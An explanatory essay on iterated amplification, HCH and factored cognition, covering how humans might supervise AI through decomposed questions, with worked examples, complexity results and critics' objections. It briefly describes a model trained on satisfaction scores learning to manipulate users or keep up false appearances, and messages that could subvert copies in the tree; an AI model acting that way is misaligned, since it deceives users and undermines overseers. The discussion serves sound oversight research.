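# Iterated amplification and HCH: answering hard questions from answers to their parts

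## What it means to answer a question through other people's answers

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions that are too large for any one person to answer or check. A person splits such a question into smaller ones, copies of an AI model answer those, and the person combines the answers. A new model is then trained to give the combined answer directly. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, proposed the method along with HCH, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions with the help of perfect imitations of themselves. Both belong to AI safety research, but the underlying idea is ordinary. People who decide a large matter rely mostly on other people's answers instead of working out every part themselves.

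*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The first step of the decomposition splits this choice into subquestions about which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with either. Comparing usefulness then involves the needs of particular routes and groups of riders, a forecast of capacity and use, and general performance, such as average speeds, waiting times and how often the system will be out of service. The forecast in turn requires looking up current usage, correcting it for measurement problems and extrapolating the trend. Comparing costs involves finding similar projects, estimating what they cost and asking how this one differs. It also involves working out what interest the city would pay on its debt, what the funds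 would earn elsewhere, and how much more weight to give the near future than the distant one.

Suppose the person at the top of this tree reads three short answers: design A serves more people, design B is a fifth cheaper, and A has a tunnel that might flood. That is enough to decide with, so the person can concentrate on how much ridership is worth a fifth of the budget, a value judgement that Christiano and colleagues expect the person to make. But the person doesn't see which past projects the helpers treated as comparable, or how they corrected the passenger counts. If a helper three levels down picked projects built on flat, dry land, the figure of a fifth is wrong, and the person can't tell that from the answer. The person also can't see where answers overlap. In the published outline, cost appears both among the things that matter to a group of riders and as the total cost of the project,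 so a person who receives only the two verdicts could count some of the same money twice.

Christiano and colleagues wrote this outline as an illustration and did not have anyone answer its questions. They require only that someone who has read the subanswers does better on the main question than someone who hasn't, so the division need not be efficient or especially good. This low standard makes sense for training, because even a small improvement gives the model something to learn from and build on, but a city would want a much higher one before starting construction.

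### Where a model's lessons come from

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. To train it, developers run it on examples, compare its output with a standard, which researchers call the training signal, and adjust the settings so that the next output comes a little closer to that standard. In Go, a computer can supply the training signal by checking who won. For most useful work, people supply it by demonstrating the task or rating the model's output. For example, they can label thousands of photographs so that the model learns to produce the same labels. If they rate its output instead, it learns to produce more of what they rate highly.

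Neither imitation nor ratings work well on the transit question. A model that imitates people's judgements of transit designs will be roughly as good as those people, who may be far from the best possible. Ratings need a rater who can tell a good comparison from a bad one, which was the original difficulty. Waiting to see how real transit systems turn out would take ten years for each new data point. Christiano and colleagues call such tasks "beyond human scale", meaning that no single person can do them or take in enough to judge how well somebody else did.

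Replacing long-term benefit with something easier to measure provides plenty of training signal, but the model may keep improving at the wrong thing. User satisfaction, for example, is easy to collect and usually goes along with long-term benefit. But a model trained hard on satisfaction scores may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users, if that raises the scores faster than serving them does. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

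Amplification makes a question-answerer stronger by letting a person coordinate several copies of it, which yields a better training signal from the same person. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a shorter announcement of the same work, sets out the two assumptions behind it, using the defence of a computer network as an example. The first is that a person given a piece of the task can name the clear smaller parts that make it up, such as attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The second is that a person can do the smallest pieces unaided, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. If both hold, people's judgements about small things can be combined into a training signal for large things that they can't judge.

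This process is slow because every answer now takes a person and several helpers, and the work multiplies at each level if the helpers have helpers of their own. Distillation addresses this by training one model to give directly the answers that the slower, larger process would give. AI developers routinely do something like this. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* describes training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's outputs as a cheap way to reproduce most or all of the stronger one's performance. Christiano's scheme is unusual in that the new model imitates a person working with helpers.

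Iterated amplification alternates the two steps, so that a person can delegate to each distilled model in the next round. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the scheme, illustrates this with a personal assistant. A person starts with a model roughly as good as an assistant and has one copy find a time for the team meeting, another handle the client's lunch order and another handle the client's budget. Using the copies' quick answers, the person does a better job than they could alone. The next model learns to do the whole job to this higher standard, and the person then delegates to copies of that model.

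Iterated amplification is a form of scalable oversight, which covers methods for people to supervise AI work that they could not judge unaided. It is one of the older proposals of this kind and still mostly a proposal. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists it among techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, though laboratories don't publish everything about how they train their models. Still, eight years is a long time for a method to go without a public trial on the kind of task that motivated it.

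### Helpers who never see the whole

All of this depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, which is that people can do hard thinking as many small, self-contained tasks, with workers who never see the whole. One can examine this hypothesis without any AI. The name comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation that set out to test it. *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of whom also gets 15 minutes and replies at once. You could clearly do more than you could alone. If each of the 100 also had 100 assistants, the 10,100 helpers would put in over 2,500 hours between them, more than a year of full-time work, though none would have thought about anything for more than 15 minutes. The hypothesis concerns whether all that work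 is worth anything like a year of one person's work.

The demanding requirement is that a subtask be self-contained, meaning that somebody can do it knowing only what the asker has passed on. "What did these five tram lines cost per kilometre?" is self-contained, but "Are these costs reasonable?" isn't, because the helper would have to know what the city is building and what else it might do with the money. The item "identify comparable projects" in the transit outline isn't self-contained either, because it doesn't say in what respect the projects should be comparable. The asker would have to specify the length of the line, the kind of ground, local wages and whatever else makes two projects alike, which requires already knowing what matters. The asker would then still be doing much of the thinking that dividing the question was supposed to hand to helpers.

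Helpers can still look things up. Christiano and colleagues consider questions about a hundred-page design document that is too long for the person to read, and let the person open small parts of it as needed. They hope the person can break such a question into pieces that depend on smaller and smaller parts of the document, until each depends on an isolated fact. But some features of a design depend on several parts at once. For example, whether the buses arrive in time to meet the trains depends on both timetables. The standard remedy, used in the network example, is to make the interaction a subquestion of its own, which works as long as somebody thinks to ask it.

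In an ordinary team, people often notice and share facts that matter to the larger question, without anyone having planned it. Suppose everyone in a planning office knows they are comparing two transit designs. If the engineer pricing a tunnel under the river knows that the other design doesn't cross the river at all, she will mention it at lunch. A helper who has received only the question "What does a 900-metre tunnel in wet clay cost?" has no reason to think of the other design and nobody to tell about it.

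Christiano and colleagues argue that copies of a model are in some ways easier to coordinate than a human team. Ten copies that do only 10% better than one still produce a useful training signal, so the collaboration can be very inefficient. The copies can also work one after another, so they can handle tasks that people couldn't do in parallel, and there are no careers or office politics to manage. Human organisations outperform individuals in many fields even without these advantages, which the paper takes as support for its key assumption that a person coordinating several copies can outperform a single copy. The success of organisations does support this modest assumption, but it is weaker evidence for the factored cognition hypothesis, because organisations may owe much of their success to people who know what the work is for.

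Ought accepted this restriction because it needed training data. Training a model on thinking requires a record of it, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get one was to have people deliberate through explicit steps in narrow contexts. A planner's 20 years of experience leave no such record. When a helper answers an isolated question, everything the helper saw can be recorded with the reply as a training example.

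### Three questions to keep apart

This approach raises at least three separate questions. Can anyone divide a hard question so that answers to its parts help answer the whole? Does a model that learns to imitate the divided process keep what was good about it? And what justifies a reader in relying on the final answer?

Whether a question can be divided well depends on the question and on the people available to divide it, and better training can't make up for a bad division. The transit outline puts expected usage and waiting times on separate branches, but crowds lengthen waits and long waits drive people back to their cars. Two helpers who each treat the other's figure as fixed can therefore both be careful and both be wrong. A model could imitate the resulting forecast perfectly, and a city council that had compared earlier forecasts with actual passenger numbers would rightly discount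 it, but the city would still lack a good forecast. Nobody knows how common such questions are. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes which tasks can be usefully decomposed as an open question, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls it unclear whether iterated amplification or related methods work for research tasks that are fuzzy and hard to supervise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) avoids the problem by leaving the task whole and dividing the supervision among experts, each of whom says which answers are *not* correct within their own field. This provides less information than a right answer would, but nobody has to divide the task.

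Imitation can fail even when the question was divided well. Suppose a tree of careful people compares many pairs of designs, and the design with the lower construction estimate usually wins. A model trained on the verdicts might learn only to pick the cheaper design. It would agree with the tree nearly every time but fail on the one pair where the cheaper design floods. Cotra therefore makes it a separate condition that distillation keeps the model working towards what the person wants. Her other conditions are that amplification does the same and that some people can reach arbitrarily high ability by delegating. She thinks all three are necessary but probably not sufficient. A council could catch the bad model by having people work through the whole tree for a sample of questions and comparing the results, which would give it good grounds to reject the model.

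Christiano and colleagues discard the decomposition into subquestions after training, and they say the model will generally reach its answers in some other way. They see this as an advantage, since solving the parts of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But it also means that a reader may not be able to check an answer by tracing it through the answers to its subquestions.

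Even if the question divides well and the model imitates the process perfectly, the council receives the right answer in one line and can't tell it from a confident wrong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that much work on scalable oversight uses oversight to produce training signals, whereas once a model is in use, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one answer. People who rely on a human expert are in the same position. The paper's guarantees for such a person depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If both rates are one in ten, a single check misses a false claim at most about 20% of the time, and three independent checks all miss it less than 1% of the time. But if the person's error rate reflects one in ten people misunderstanding the check in the same way every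 round, the risk can stay near 10% however often they repeat it.

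## HCH: a person who can consult copies of themselves

Real helpers differ in skill, misunderstand instructions and cost money, so when a tree of them fails, it is hard to tell whether the method or the helpers caused the failure. HCH avoids this problem by assuming that every helper is as able and well-meaning as the person at the top, and that more helpers are always available.

Christiano posted the definition of HCH in January 2016 and republished it as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In it, a man called Hugh has a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine to help him. The answer therefore comes from a Hugh with a machine, whose own answers depend on another Hugh with a machine, and so on without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name is recursive, like the definition.

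HCH is easier to explain from the bottom up. A level 0 Hugh has no machine and has to think alone. A level 1 Hugh can ask level 0 Hughs questions, and a level 2 Hugh can ask level 1 Hughs. H(q, M) is the answer Hugh gives to question q when he can consult M. Then M₀(q) = H(q, nobody), M₁(q) = H(q, M₀), and in general Mₙ₊₁(q) = H(q, Mₙ). HCH is a machine M for which adding another level changes none of the answers, so M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q.

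That equation can have several solutions. If Hugh answers hard yes-or-no questions by asking the machine the same question and repeating its reply, a machine that always answers yes satisfies the definition, and so does one that always answers no. A commenter on the post, cousin_it, raised a worse case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined unless the chains of questions end. He replied that if there is a bad solution, someone has to rule it out, because he wouldn't count on a method to find the right one by itself.

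Hugh can make the chains end. Another commenter, Vaniver, suggested that he answer what he can and divide only what he can't, pass along a note of how finely the question has already been divided, and send back "I didn't know how to make progress" when stuck. If every question comes with a limit on further divisions, Hugh's behaviour determines the answer. Richard Kennaway objected that Hugh then gets only what he would have got unaided, but faster. This is roughly right for a small tree, since a patient Hugh with a notebook could do each copy's work in turn. But a large tree takes more work than he could do in a lifetime, so without the extra speed he would never get an answer.

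### What the definition was for

Suppose somebody wants an AI system to do what its user would approve of after thinking the matter through. The user's first reaction is easy to obtain but may be hasty or ignorant, and the user hasn't formed a considered judgment yet. *Implementing our considered judgment*, an earlier post by Christiano, defines considered judgment as the result of an imagined process in which a person spends a few days on a question, with all the normal tools and an oracle that will answer any other question. The oracle replies with the person's considered judgment on that other question, meaning whatever the same process would have produced if the person had started with it.

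This definition refers only to what one person would write down in a particular situation, so it doesn't have to say what wisdom is. In 2016 Christiano called HCH the best way he had to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, while admitting that it had plenty of problems. HCH doesn't make Hugh wise, though. If he never asks what could go wrong, his copies won't either, and Christiano's hopes for the scheme depend on the human being "suitably prudent and wise".

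HCH is also what iterated amplification would approach if nothing went wrong in training. With perfect distillation, each round adds one level, so after n rounds the model answers as Mₙ would. People can therefore ask separately whether HCH would be safe and whether training gets close to it and does so safely.

Christiano also defined a version of HCH for the imperfect predictors used in actual training. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. This differs from P's prediction of HCH. Developers can collect examples of what Hugh says after consulting P, but not of what the endless tree says. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions but to be easier to build. It can't be more capable than P, and he guessed that it would be less capable. He also saw a tension between capability and safety, because a more guarded Hugh gets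 less out of his helpers but is more likely to reach answers that reflect his interests.

A trained model resembles HCH only in the answers it gives. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, with which Christiano had no major disagreements, says that people commonly misunderstand this.

### A tree with a budget

If each copy has 15 minutes and can ask up to five subquestions, down to four levels below the top, the levels hold up to 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 copies. That makes up to 781 copies and about 195 hours of work, or nearly five weeks at a full-time job. If the copies on each level work at the same time, the process takes at most 75 minutes. Yet no copy sees more than one question and five answers, and the 625 at the bottom see only a question.

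If each answer is limited to 200 words, everything the other 780 copies found out has to reach the top in 1,000 words. A decisive fact found at the bottom gets there only if the copy who finds it mentions it and three more copies each pass it on. Copies can also pass mistakes up the tree. If each copy errs 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 781 answers are right is about 0.04%. The copies therefore have to catch one another's mistakes, for instance by asking for the same thing in two ways, though this works only for slips and not for anything Hugh has always misunderstood.

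The earlier post uses the example of how long a flight takes, which depends on the weather, the crew's competence and congestion at the destination. The crew's competence depends in turn on that of each member. Here is how Hugh might work out how long tomorrow's flight will take, using invented numbers.

Hugh asks one copy how long the plane will be in the air, given the wind. That copy asks three more questions and learns that the route is 5,600 km, that the plane flies at 900 km/h in still air, and that the forecast headwind averages 100 km/h. He divides 5,600 by 800 and replies that it will take seven hours. Another copy is asked how long the plane might wait to land. He learns that 44 planes are due in that hour and that the airport can land 40, so the last of them waits about six minutes. A copy who is asked "How competent is the crew?" asks about the captain and the first officer separately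 and sends back careful descriptions of their characters. Nobody told him that Hugh wanted to know the length of the flight, and the descriptions hardly bear on it. Hugh ignores them and concludes that the flight will take up to seven hours and six minutes.

Every step of this is sensible, but the answer may still be far from correct. If the wind closes a runway, the airport lands only 30 planes an hour, and the last of the 44 waits 28 minutes. Another copy, two levels down on a different branch of the tree, had the forecast open, but the copy working on landing delays didn't think to ask about the wind.

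We can only guess how far a much larger budget would go. In the same comment thread, cousin_it asked Christiano what ten levels of people could manage with ten queries and one day each. That tree has about 1.1 billion copies, who together work for three million years. Christiano thought this was roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if messages could contain references, but added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it answered that a day isn't enough even to get fluent with calculus, which is the basis of the objection that short deliberations can't replace long learning.

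### Follow-up questions and references

Researchers now call the version described so far weak HCH. Each copy answers one question and is not consulted again. Christiano later defined strong HCH, in which Hugh can ask a copy follow-up questions, and the copy remembers what he learned while answering the earlier ones. Hugh's messages can also contain references to other copies. He can pass on a reference, like a phone number, without knowing what the copy it reaches will say. According to Zhu's FAQ, Christiano came to mean strong HCH whenever he wrote "HCH", while most other people meant weak HCH, so older discussions are easy to misread.

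With references, Hugh could have given the copy working on landing delays the number of the copy who had studied the wind. Someone would still have to think of calling, but a call takes less work than starting the weather question over. References matter more for material that is too long to read. Under weak HCH, Hugh can't put a 300-page engineering report into a question that a copy has 15 minutes to answer. Under strong HCH, he can send a reference to the report, and the copy can open the two pages he needs.

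The FAQ uses the same feature to explain how someone who knows no calculus could design a rocket. Knowledge would build up in a memory that all the copies share, and each person would act as a worker in a larger system, like an ant in a colony. Zhu admits to being somewhat confused about the details, and the confusion seems warranted, since the analogy leaves out who decides what goes into the memory and who notices when it is wrong.

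Strong HCH also makes an answer harder to check. In weak HCH, a copy's answer depends only on the question he received, so a doubter can ask that question again and look at how the copy divides it. In strong HCH, where copies have memories and contacts, the answer may also depend on a much earlier exchange, which the doubter would have to examine too.

### What the tree can compute

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, worked out lower limits on what each version could compute. He used complexity theory, which sorts problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the question. P contains the problems that can be solved in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. PSPACE puts the same limit on memory and allows any amount of time. EXP allows time that grows exponentially, and R contains every yes-or-no problem that some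 program is certain to settle eventually.

The proofs treat Hugh as someone who can reliably solve any problem in P and nothing harder. They also assume that the model he consults has no limits of its own and that training has worked perfectly, so that M(q) = H(q, M) holds exactly. A scheme "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, Hugh could follow some strategy that would make the model's answers correct. Under these assumptions, a model that only imitates an unaided Hugh accesses P. Hubinger first showed that weak HCH accesses at least PSPACE, and *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) then raised this to EXP. Strong HCH accesses R.

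The strategies show the effect of the difference in messages. Any computation can run on a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a strip of paper divided into cells, a head over one cell, and a rule for what to write there and which way to move next. In the PSPACE strategy, Hugh receives the whole strip, carries out one step and sends the altered strip to the next copy of himself. This works only while the strip is short enough for him to read.

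In the EXP strategy, each person sees only a few cells of the strip. Suppose someone asks Hugh what state the machine is in at step 1,000,000 and what symbol is under its head. He asks his copies for the state and the symbol under the head at step 999,999, and for the symbols in the cells to the left and right. He then applies the rule to work out the next step. His copies ask the same kind of questions about step 999,998, and so on back to step 0, where everyone knows the answer because the strip is blank. The number 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, so a short question can refer to a very distant step, which extends the tree's reach from PSPACE to EXP. References remove even that limit, because Hugh can read the cell under the head and pass on references to the rest of the strip, however long it is.

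These trees repeat a huge amount of work. If every copy asks his subquestions afresh, the number of copies needed for a million-step computation has about 300,000 digits, though at most about a trillion of their questions are different. A model that had learned all the answers could skip the tree, but the proof assumes such a model without giving a way to train one.

The assumption about Hugh isn't realistic either. Multiplying a trillion numbers is a problem in P, and no person can do it. People who discussed the results also pointed out that if no physical machine can reach the perfect solution, a safety argument about that solution doesn't apply to any machine we could build. Hubinger agreed that we need guarantees that hold for imperfect solutions, but didn't think this counted against the schemes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) still thinks the general approach is worth pursuing.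 In *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda, AISI asks when schemes in which people supervise more capable systems have desirable equilibria, when they are provably impossible, and how to bound their error.

The results show that a tree can do very long computations even when messages are short and nobody has an overview, provided that somebody already has the rule for each step. Nobody has such a rule for choosing between two transit designs, so the results aren't evidence about transit systems.

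### Casual workers or a shared procedure

In these proofs, Hugh acts like a clerk following a rule book. William Saunders, another AI safety researcher, argued that people should keep a picture like this in mind when they ask whether HCH would be safe, because the more natural picture, a crowd of casual workers, misleads them. In that picture, Bob, hired online, reads a question, thinks briefly, asks other workers a few subquestions and writes an answer. Saunders didn't think the result could be trusted just because Bob means well and reasons in ordinary human ways, and anyone can read the messages. A very large crowd of well-meaning Bobs could still hand the work over to some unsafe process, by accident or because it seemed a good idea at the time.

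At the opposite extreme, a lookup table replaces Bob as the "human" in HCH. A research team led by Alice writes down 100 million possible queries and, for each, the subquestions to ask and a bit of code that combines the replies. The case for trusting the table rests on the team's knowledge, proofs and tests. Between the two extremes, Bob takes the place of a table that would be too large to write. Alice's team writes a manual on how to divide questions safely, and Bob studies it and applies it while the team monitors his work. Saunders compares this with translation, since people can learn to translate any ten-word English sentence into German even though nobody could list translations of them all.

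The definition of HCH allows this. Hugh can train on the manual for a year before anyone copies him, so every copy starts his 15 minutes already trained. In the flight example, a manual might require every copy to list the conditions his answer depends on. The copy working on landing delays would have had to write "if all runways are open", and Hugh could have checked that against the forecast.

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, replied that the manual gives up part of what made the approach attractive. People had hoped that a system which learned to reason from humans would cope with problems its designers hadn't foreseen. If the copies mostly carry out instructions, the designers must again find and solve every critical problem in advance. Saunders partly conceded this. He thought a person with a manual would still do better than a table, since a person can understand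 a question with a typo in it, but he agreed that the manual has to contain a way to correct every kind of mistake that matters. I think Dai's argument is stronger on safety, though a manual could still make the answers much more useful.

### Short messages as protection

A copy can also go wrong because of something he reads. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a series of messages that makes someone stop behaving cooperatively, which here covers being honest, volunteering helpful information and following instructions. A misleading philosophical argument or blackmail might do this. An opponent could put the attack into the original question, or copies in the tree could come across one by chance while searching through ideas. The risk grows with the number of copies. If each of the 781 copies has one chance in a thousand of meeting such a message,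 the chance that at least one does is about 54%. That copy may then pass the attack on, and what works on one Hugh will probably work on the others.

The proposed protection again relies on decomposition. Suppose there were a measure of query complexity, and a group could always answer a query by breaking it into less complex pieces, until it reached pieces that nobody can break down further. Suppose also that any attack on a single person must have at least a certain complexity. Christiano hoped that the pieces could all stay below that level. The group could then handle very complex queries, including hostile ones, without any member reading enough to be misled.

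This calls for very short messages. Saunders distinguishes high-bandwidth from low-bandwidth oversight. In high-bandwidth oversight, Hugh has between 15 minutes and a day and reads as much as he has time for. In low-bandwidth oversight, everything he reads comes from a fixed, finite set of possible inputs, and he can pass longer material along by reference but can't look at it. Christiano speculated that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ inputs cover every two-word phrase, and 10³⁰ cover every seven-word phrase.

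Someone who reads two words at a time can't use most of what he knows. For example, he can't glance at a photograph and see a cat. Because the set of possible inputs is finite, the team could in principle record what Hugh does with each one and replace him with the record, so anyone who doubts that a lookup table could do a task should doubt that low-bandwidth Hugh could. Christiano tried to show that low bandwidth doesn't rule out tasks like recognizing a cat. He used a game in which two players disagree about a picture and support their claims with ever simpler ones, such as that two lines along the left ear meet at 60 degrees, until the judge has to look at only a single pixel. After three rounds, which is very little evidence, he believed that an honest player could win quite easily, and that the same steps in reverse would let a tree of copies classify the picture.

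Tasks with no obvious steps are harder for HCH. Christiano accepted that low-bandwidth Hugh would translate less well than an ordinary person who reads the whole text, and suggested that Hugh learn to make safe use of outside resources such as human translators. Dividing a question can cause trouble even when the division looks harmless. Saunders gives the example of splitting "What does the user want me to do?" into what the user's values are and which action is best by those values. The copy who answers the second question will search hard for the action that best fits an approximate description of the user, and nobody on that branch will consider what the user would object to.

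Saunders also noticed that people could become overconfident by mixing up the two versions. High-bandwidth oversight is appealing because it is easy to picture and needs few philosophical problems solved beforehand. But on Saunders's reading, Christiano thought the low-bandwidth version was most likely to work, so Christiano's optimism shouldn't count in favour of the high-bandwidth version. Saunders became more nervous about the whole approach. He still thought experiments with long messages were useful, because people who can't divide a task when they can write and read whole pages won't manage it with a handful of words.

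## Whether many short deliberations can replace long learning

The questions so far have mostly needed skills Hugh already has, such as dividing a distance by a speed. Many hard questions need skills that take years to acquire, and no copy of Hugh in the tree works for years. Together, the copies can work far more hours than one person does in a career, and they can leave one another notes. People disagree about whether this can replace a long education.

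### Ramanujan's street of houses

Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician of the early twentieth century, wrote down nearly 3,900 results, many of which came to him in flashes he couldn't explain. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu asks whether HCH could know everything that an AI theorem-prover with Ramanujan's way of thinking would know. Zhu accepts that reasoning spelled out in words is enough to check such results, since later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them. But he sees no reason why such reasoning should reproduce the intuitions behind them.

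One of the stories he quotes is a good test. On a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, the house numbers below x add up to the same total as those above x. The street has between 50 and 500 houses, and the puzzle is to find n and x. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved every puzzle of this type at once. When a friend asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said that he knew on hearing the problem that the answer was a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one.

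Hugh can solve the puzzle without a flash of insight. School algebra turns the condition into x² = n(n+1)/2. He gives each of the 451 values of n from 50 to 500 to a different copy, which checks whether n(n+1)/2 is a perfect square. The copy with 288 gets 41,616, which is 204², and the others report failure. So the street has 288 houses, and the house is number 204.

Ramanujan's own answer requires another idea. Multiplying the equation by 8 and adding 1 gives (2n+1)² − 2(2x)² = 1. The solutions come from cutting off the continued fraction for √2 at every second step, which gives 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408. The last fraction gives 2n+1 = 577 and 2x = 408, so n = 288 and x = 204. A copy can check this solution in minutes, because 577² is 332,929 and twice 408² is 332,928, but Hugh can't ask a copy to check the continued fraction idea until someone has thought of it.

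He can ask for a search, though. If copies list the street lengths that work, they get 1, 8, 49 and 288. Other copies can then try simple rules until they find that multiplying the latest number by six, subtracting the one before it and adding two gives the next. The usual reply to cases like Ramanujan's is that a tree can use explicit search to rebuild a skill its members lack. The search succeeds here because the rule is short and a copy can tell at once whether it fits. Longer discoveries are much harder to find this way, and Ramanujan didn't make his by trying every possibility. With 20 symbols to choose from, there are about 10²⁶ strings of 20 symbols.

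A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* suggested that Ramanujan's thinking wasn't so different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, so if HCH can imitate winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, it should be able to imitate him too. That may be true, but the objection also applies to Fields medallists, who rely on intuitions they have trained for decades. Zhu's doubt already covered every mathematician since Ramanujan.

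### The hardest exercise in the book

A more ordinary test is whether a group of people with limited time, none of whom has read a particular textbook, could together solve its hardest exercise.

Suppose the book has 400 pages and 200 theorems, and a copy can study five pages in 15 minutes. Eighty copies can then cover the book. If a page uses a term from an earlier chapter, the copy reading it can ask someone else for the definition. Reading is therefore fairly easy to divide among copies, but choosing which theorems to use isn't. A student who has worked through the book will look at the exercise and try two or three approaches. Hugh has to ask about each theorem in turn, which takes 200 copies a total of 50 hours. If the solution combines two theorems, trying all 19,900 pairs takes nearly 5,000 hours. If it combines three, trying all 1.3 million combinations takes about 160 years of full-time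 work.

Since HCH allows any number of copies, the size of this search doesn't refute it. A real system has limited computation, but iterated amplification may not have to repeat the search every time. The tree searches once, and the next model learns to pick the promising theorems directly. Programs that play Go improve in a similar way, by learning from their own searches which moves are worth examining. Later helpers can then draw on a great deal of learning even if each works for only a few minutes. This is the best reply to the textbook case, because the equivalent of years of study happens during training.

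Whether many short deliberations can replace long learning depends on having a way to tell good results from bad ones. In Go, the rules determine who won, and in mathematics, copies of a model can check a proof line by line. A forecast of how people will travel in 20 years has no such test, so a model could learn from a long search without getting better at forecasting.

Iterated amplification could work even if no group of human volunteers passes the textbook test. Someone made this point in an online discussion, and a respondent agreed, saying that a small group would probably fail without additional tricks. Ought had talked from early on about building larger trees by automating some of the division and reusing stored answers. The respondent also explained that Ought tended to pick tasks where success would support a case for safety, even if failure wouldn't necessarily refute factored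 cognition. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it leaves no easy way to find out that the hypothesis is false.

### Ideas too large for a day

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI and a prominent critic of Christiano's approach, made the objection more precise in 2018. He imagined copies that each work for at most a day. They are clever enough to go from arithmetic to algebra in that time but have learned little other mathematics. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization.

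This method trains a neural network using information about how the slope of the network's error changes. For a network with a million settings, a full table of those changes would have a trillion entries, but the method computes what is needed without writing the table out. Yudkowsky chose it because he could think of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. Explaining a second derivative as acceleration helps only a little here.

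Long notes don't solve this problem by themselves. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a scheme in which each worker improves the previous worker's partial answer and passes it on. The group can potentially take a very large number of steps this way, as long as each worker has time to read and write the notes. But if a worker needs 300 pages of background to understand the method and can absorb only 30 in a day, the hundredth worker will have the same difficulty as the first. The group then needs either a much shorter explanation or a way to divide the material so that nobody needs all of it.

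Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people, even people with little time, to reach good enough answers eventually. Zhu, setting out Christiano's views, calculated that a fairly bright person who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in two billion years, multiplying 2,000 years of work by 100 three times to get that figure. In a tree with 13 levels, only three more than the one cousin_it described, the copies would do about three billion years of work in total if each worked for a day and asked ten questions.

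So the tree can easily supply enough hours. But this calculation doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because the estimate is about one person who keeps learning for two billion years, while the tree consists of people who start again each morning. Christiano thought the remaining disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would settle it. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes such trials with people, in which some participants divided questions and others continued one another's work.

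Yudkowsky's challenge also concerned safety. He compared the tree to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who speaks only English produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules. The man's kindness and honesty would make no difference to the replies, because he doesn't know what they mean. If the copies invent Hessian-free optimization through steps that none of them understands, their good intentions may have just as little effect on how anyone uses it.

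Christiano replied that he wanted to start with weak agents that weren't pursuing anything harmful, and combine them in ways that added ability without adding a harmful pursuit. He said he wasn't relying on good parts to make a good whole, and he accepted that well-meaning agents can together carry out a harmful process. This answers the charge that he had overlooked the problem, but the safety of the tree depends on finding ways to combine the copies without creating such a process.

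Wei Dai raised a related worry, that corrigibility is difficult to learn from small pieces of work. Corrigibility here means being willing to accept correction and careful about whether one is really helping. Christiano had offered money for criticism that would improve his understanding of the challenges, and *Prize for probable problems* lists $5,000 for Dai's post and the discussion around it. Suppose a copy receives only the question "Which of these two words will worry readers more?" The answer could be used in a flood warning or in a dishonest advertisement. A careful person who knew which would behave differently in the two cases, but this copy can't tell them apart. Hugh could attach the purpose to every question, but then each helper needs more context, and somebody has to judge how much is enough.

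### Who finds the right division

By 2022 John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thought that everyday working life had shown that people are bad at dividing hard problems. He warned readers that he was deliberately giving a one-sided version of his view, but the argument is serious. Companies would gain much from dividing intellectual work well and have long tried to, but in his experience they mostly do it poorly.

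One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. He expects that an owner who knew the law herself would usually get a better contract than the two of them working together. Suppose she plans to sell the business in two years. She doesn't mention it, because she doesn't know that a contract can forbid its transfer to a buyer. The lawyer doesn't ask, because nothing she has told him suggests a sale. Each could have answered the other's question in a minute, but to think of the question, each needed to know something that only the other knew.

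The same thing can happen between Hugh and his copies. He may not know enough to ask the question that would show him what he is missing. Dividing a problem that someone has already solved is much easier. Strong language models can reliably break a finished solution into useful steps. Models can also solve some very hard problems, but only when someone gives them the high-level steps.

One reply is that people also come to understand a new problem by dividing it, so Hugh could begin by asking what he needs to understand. This may help him, but choosing that first question well requires some of the understanding he lacks.

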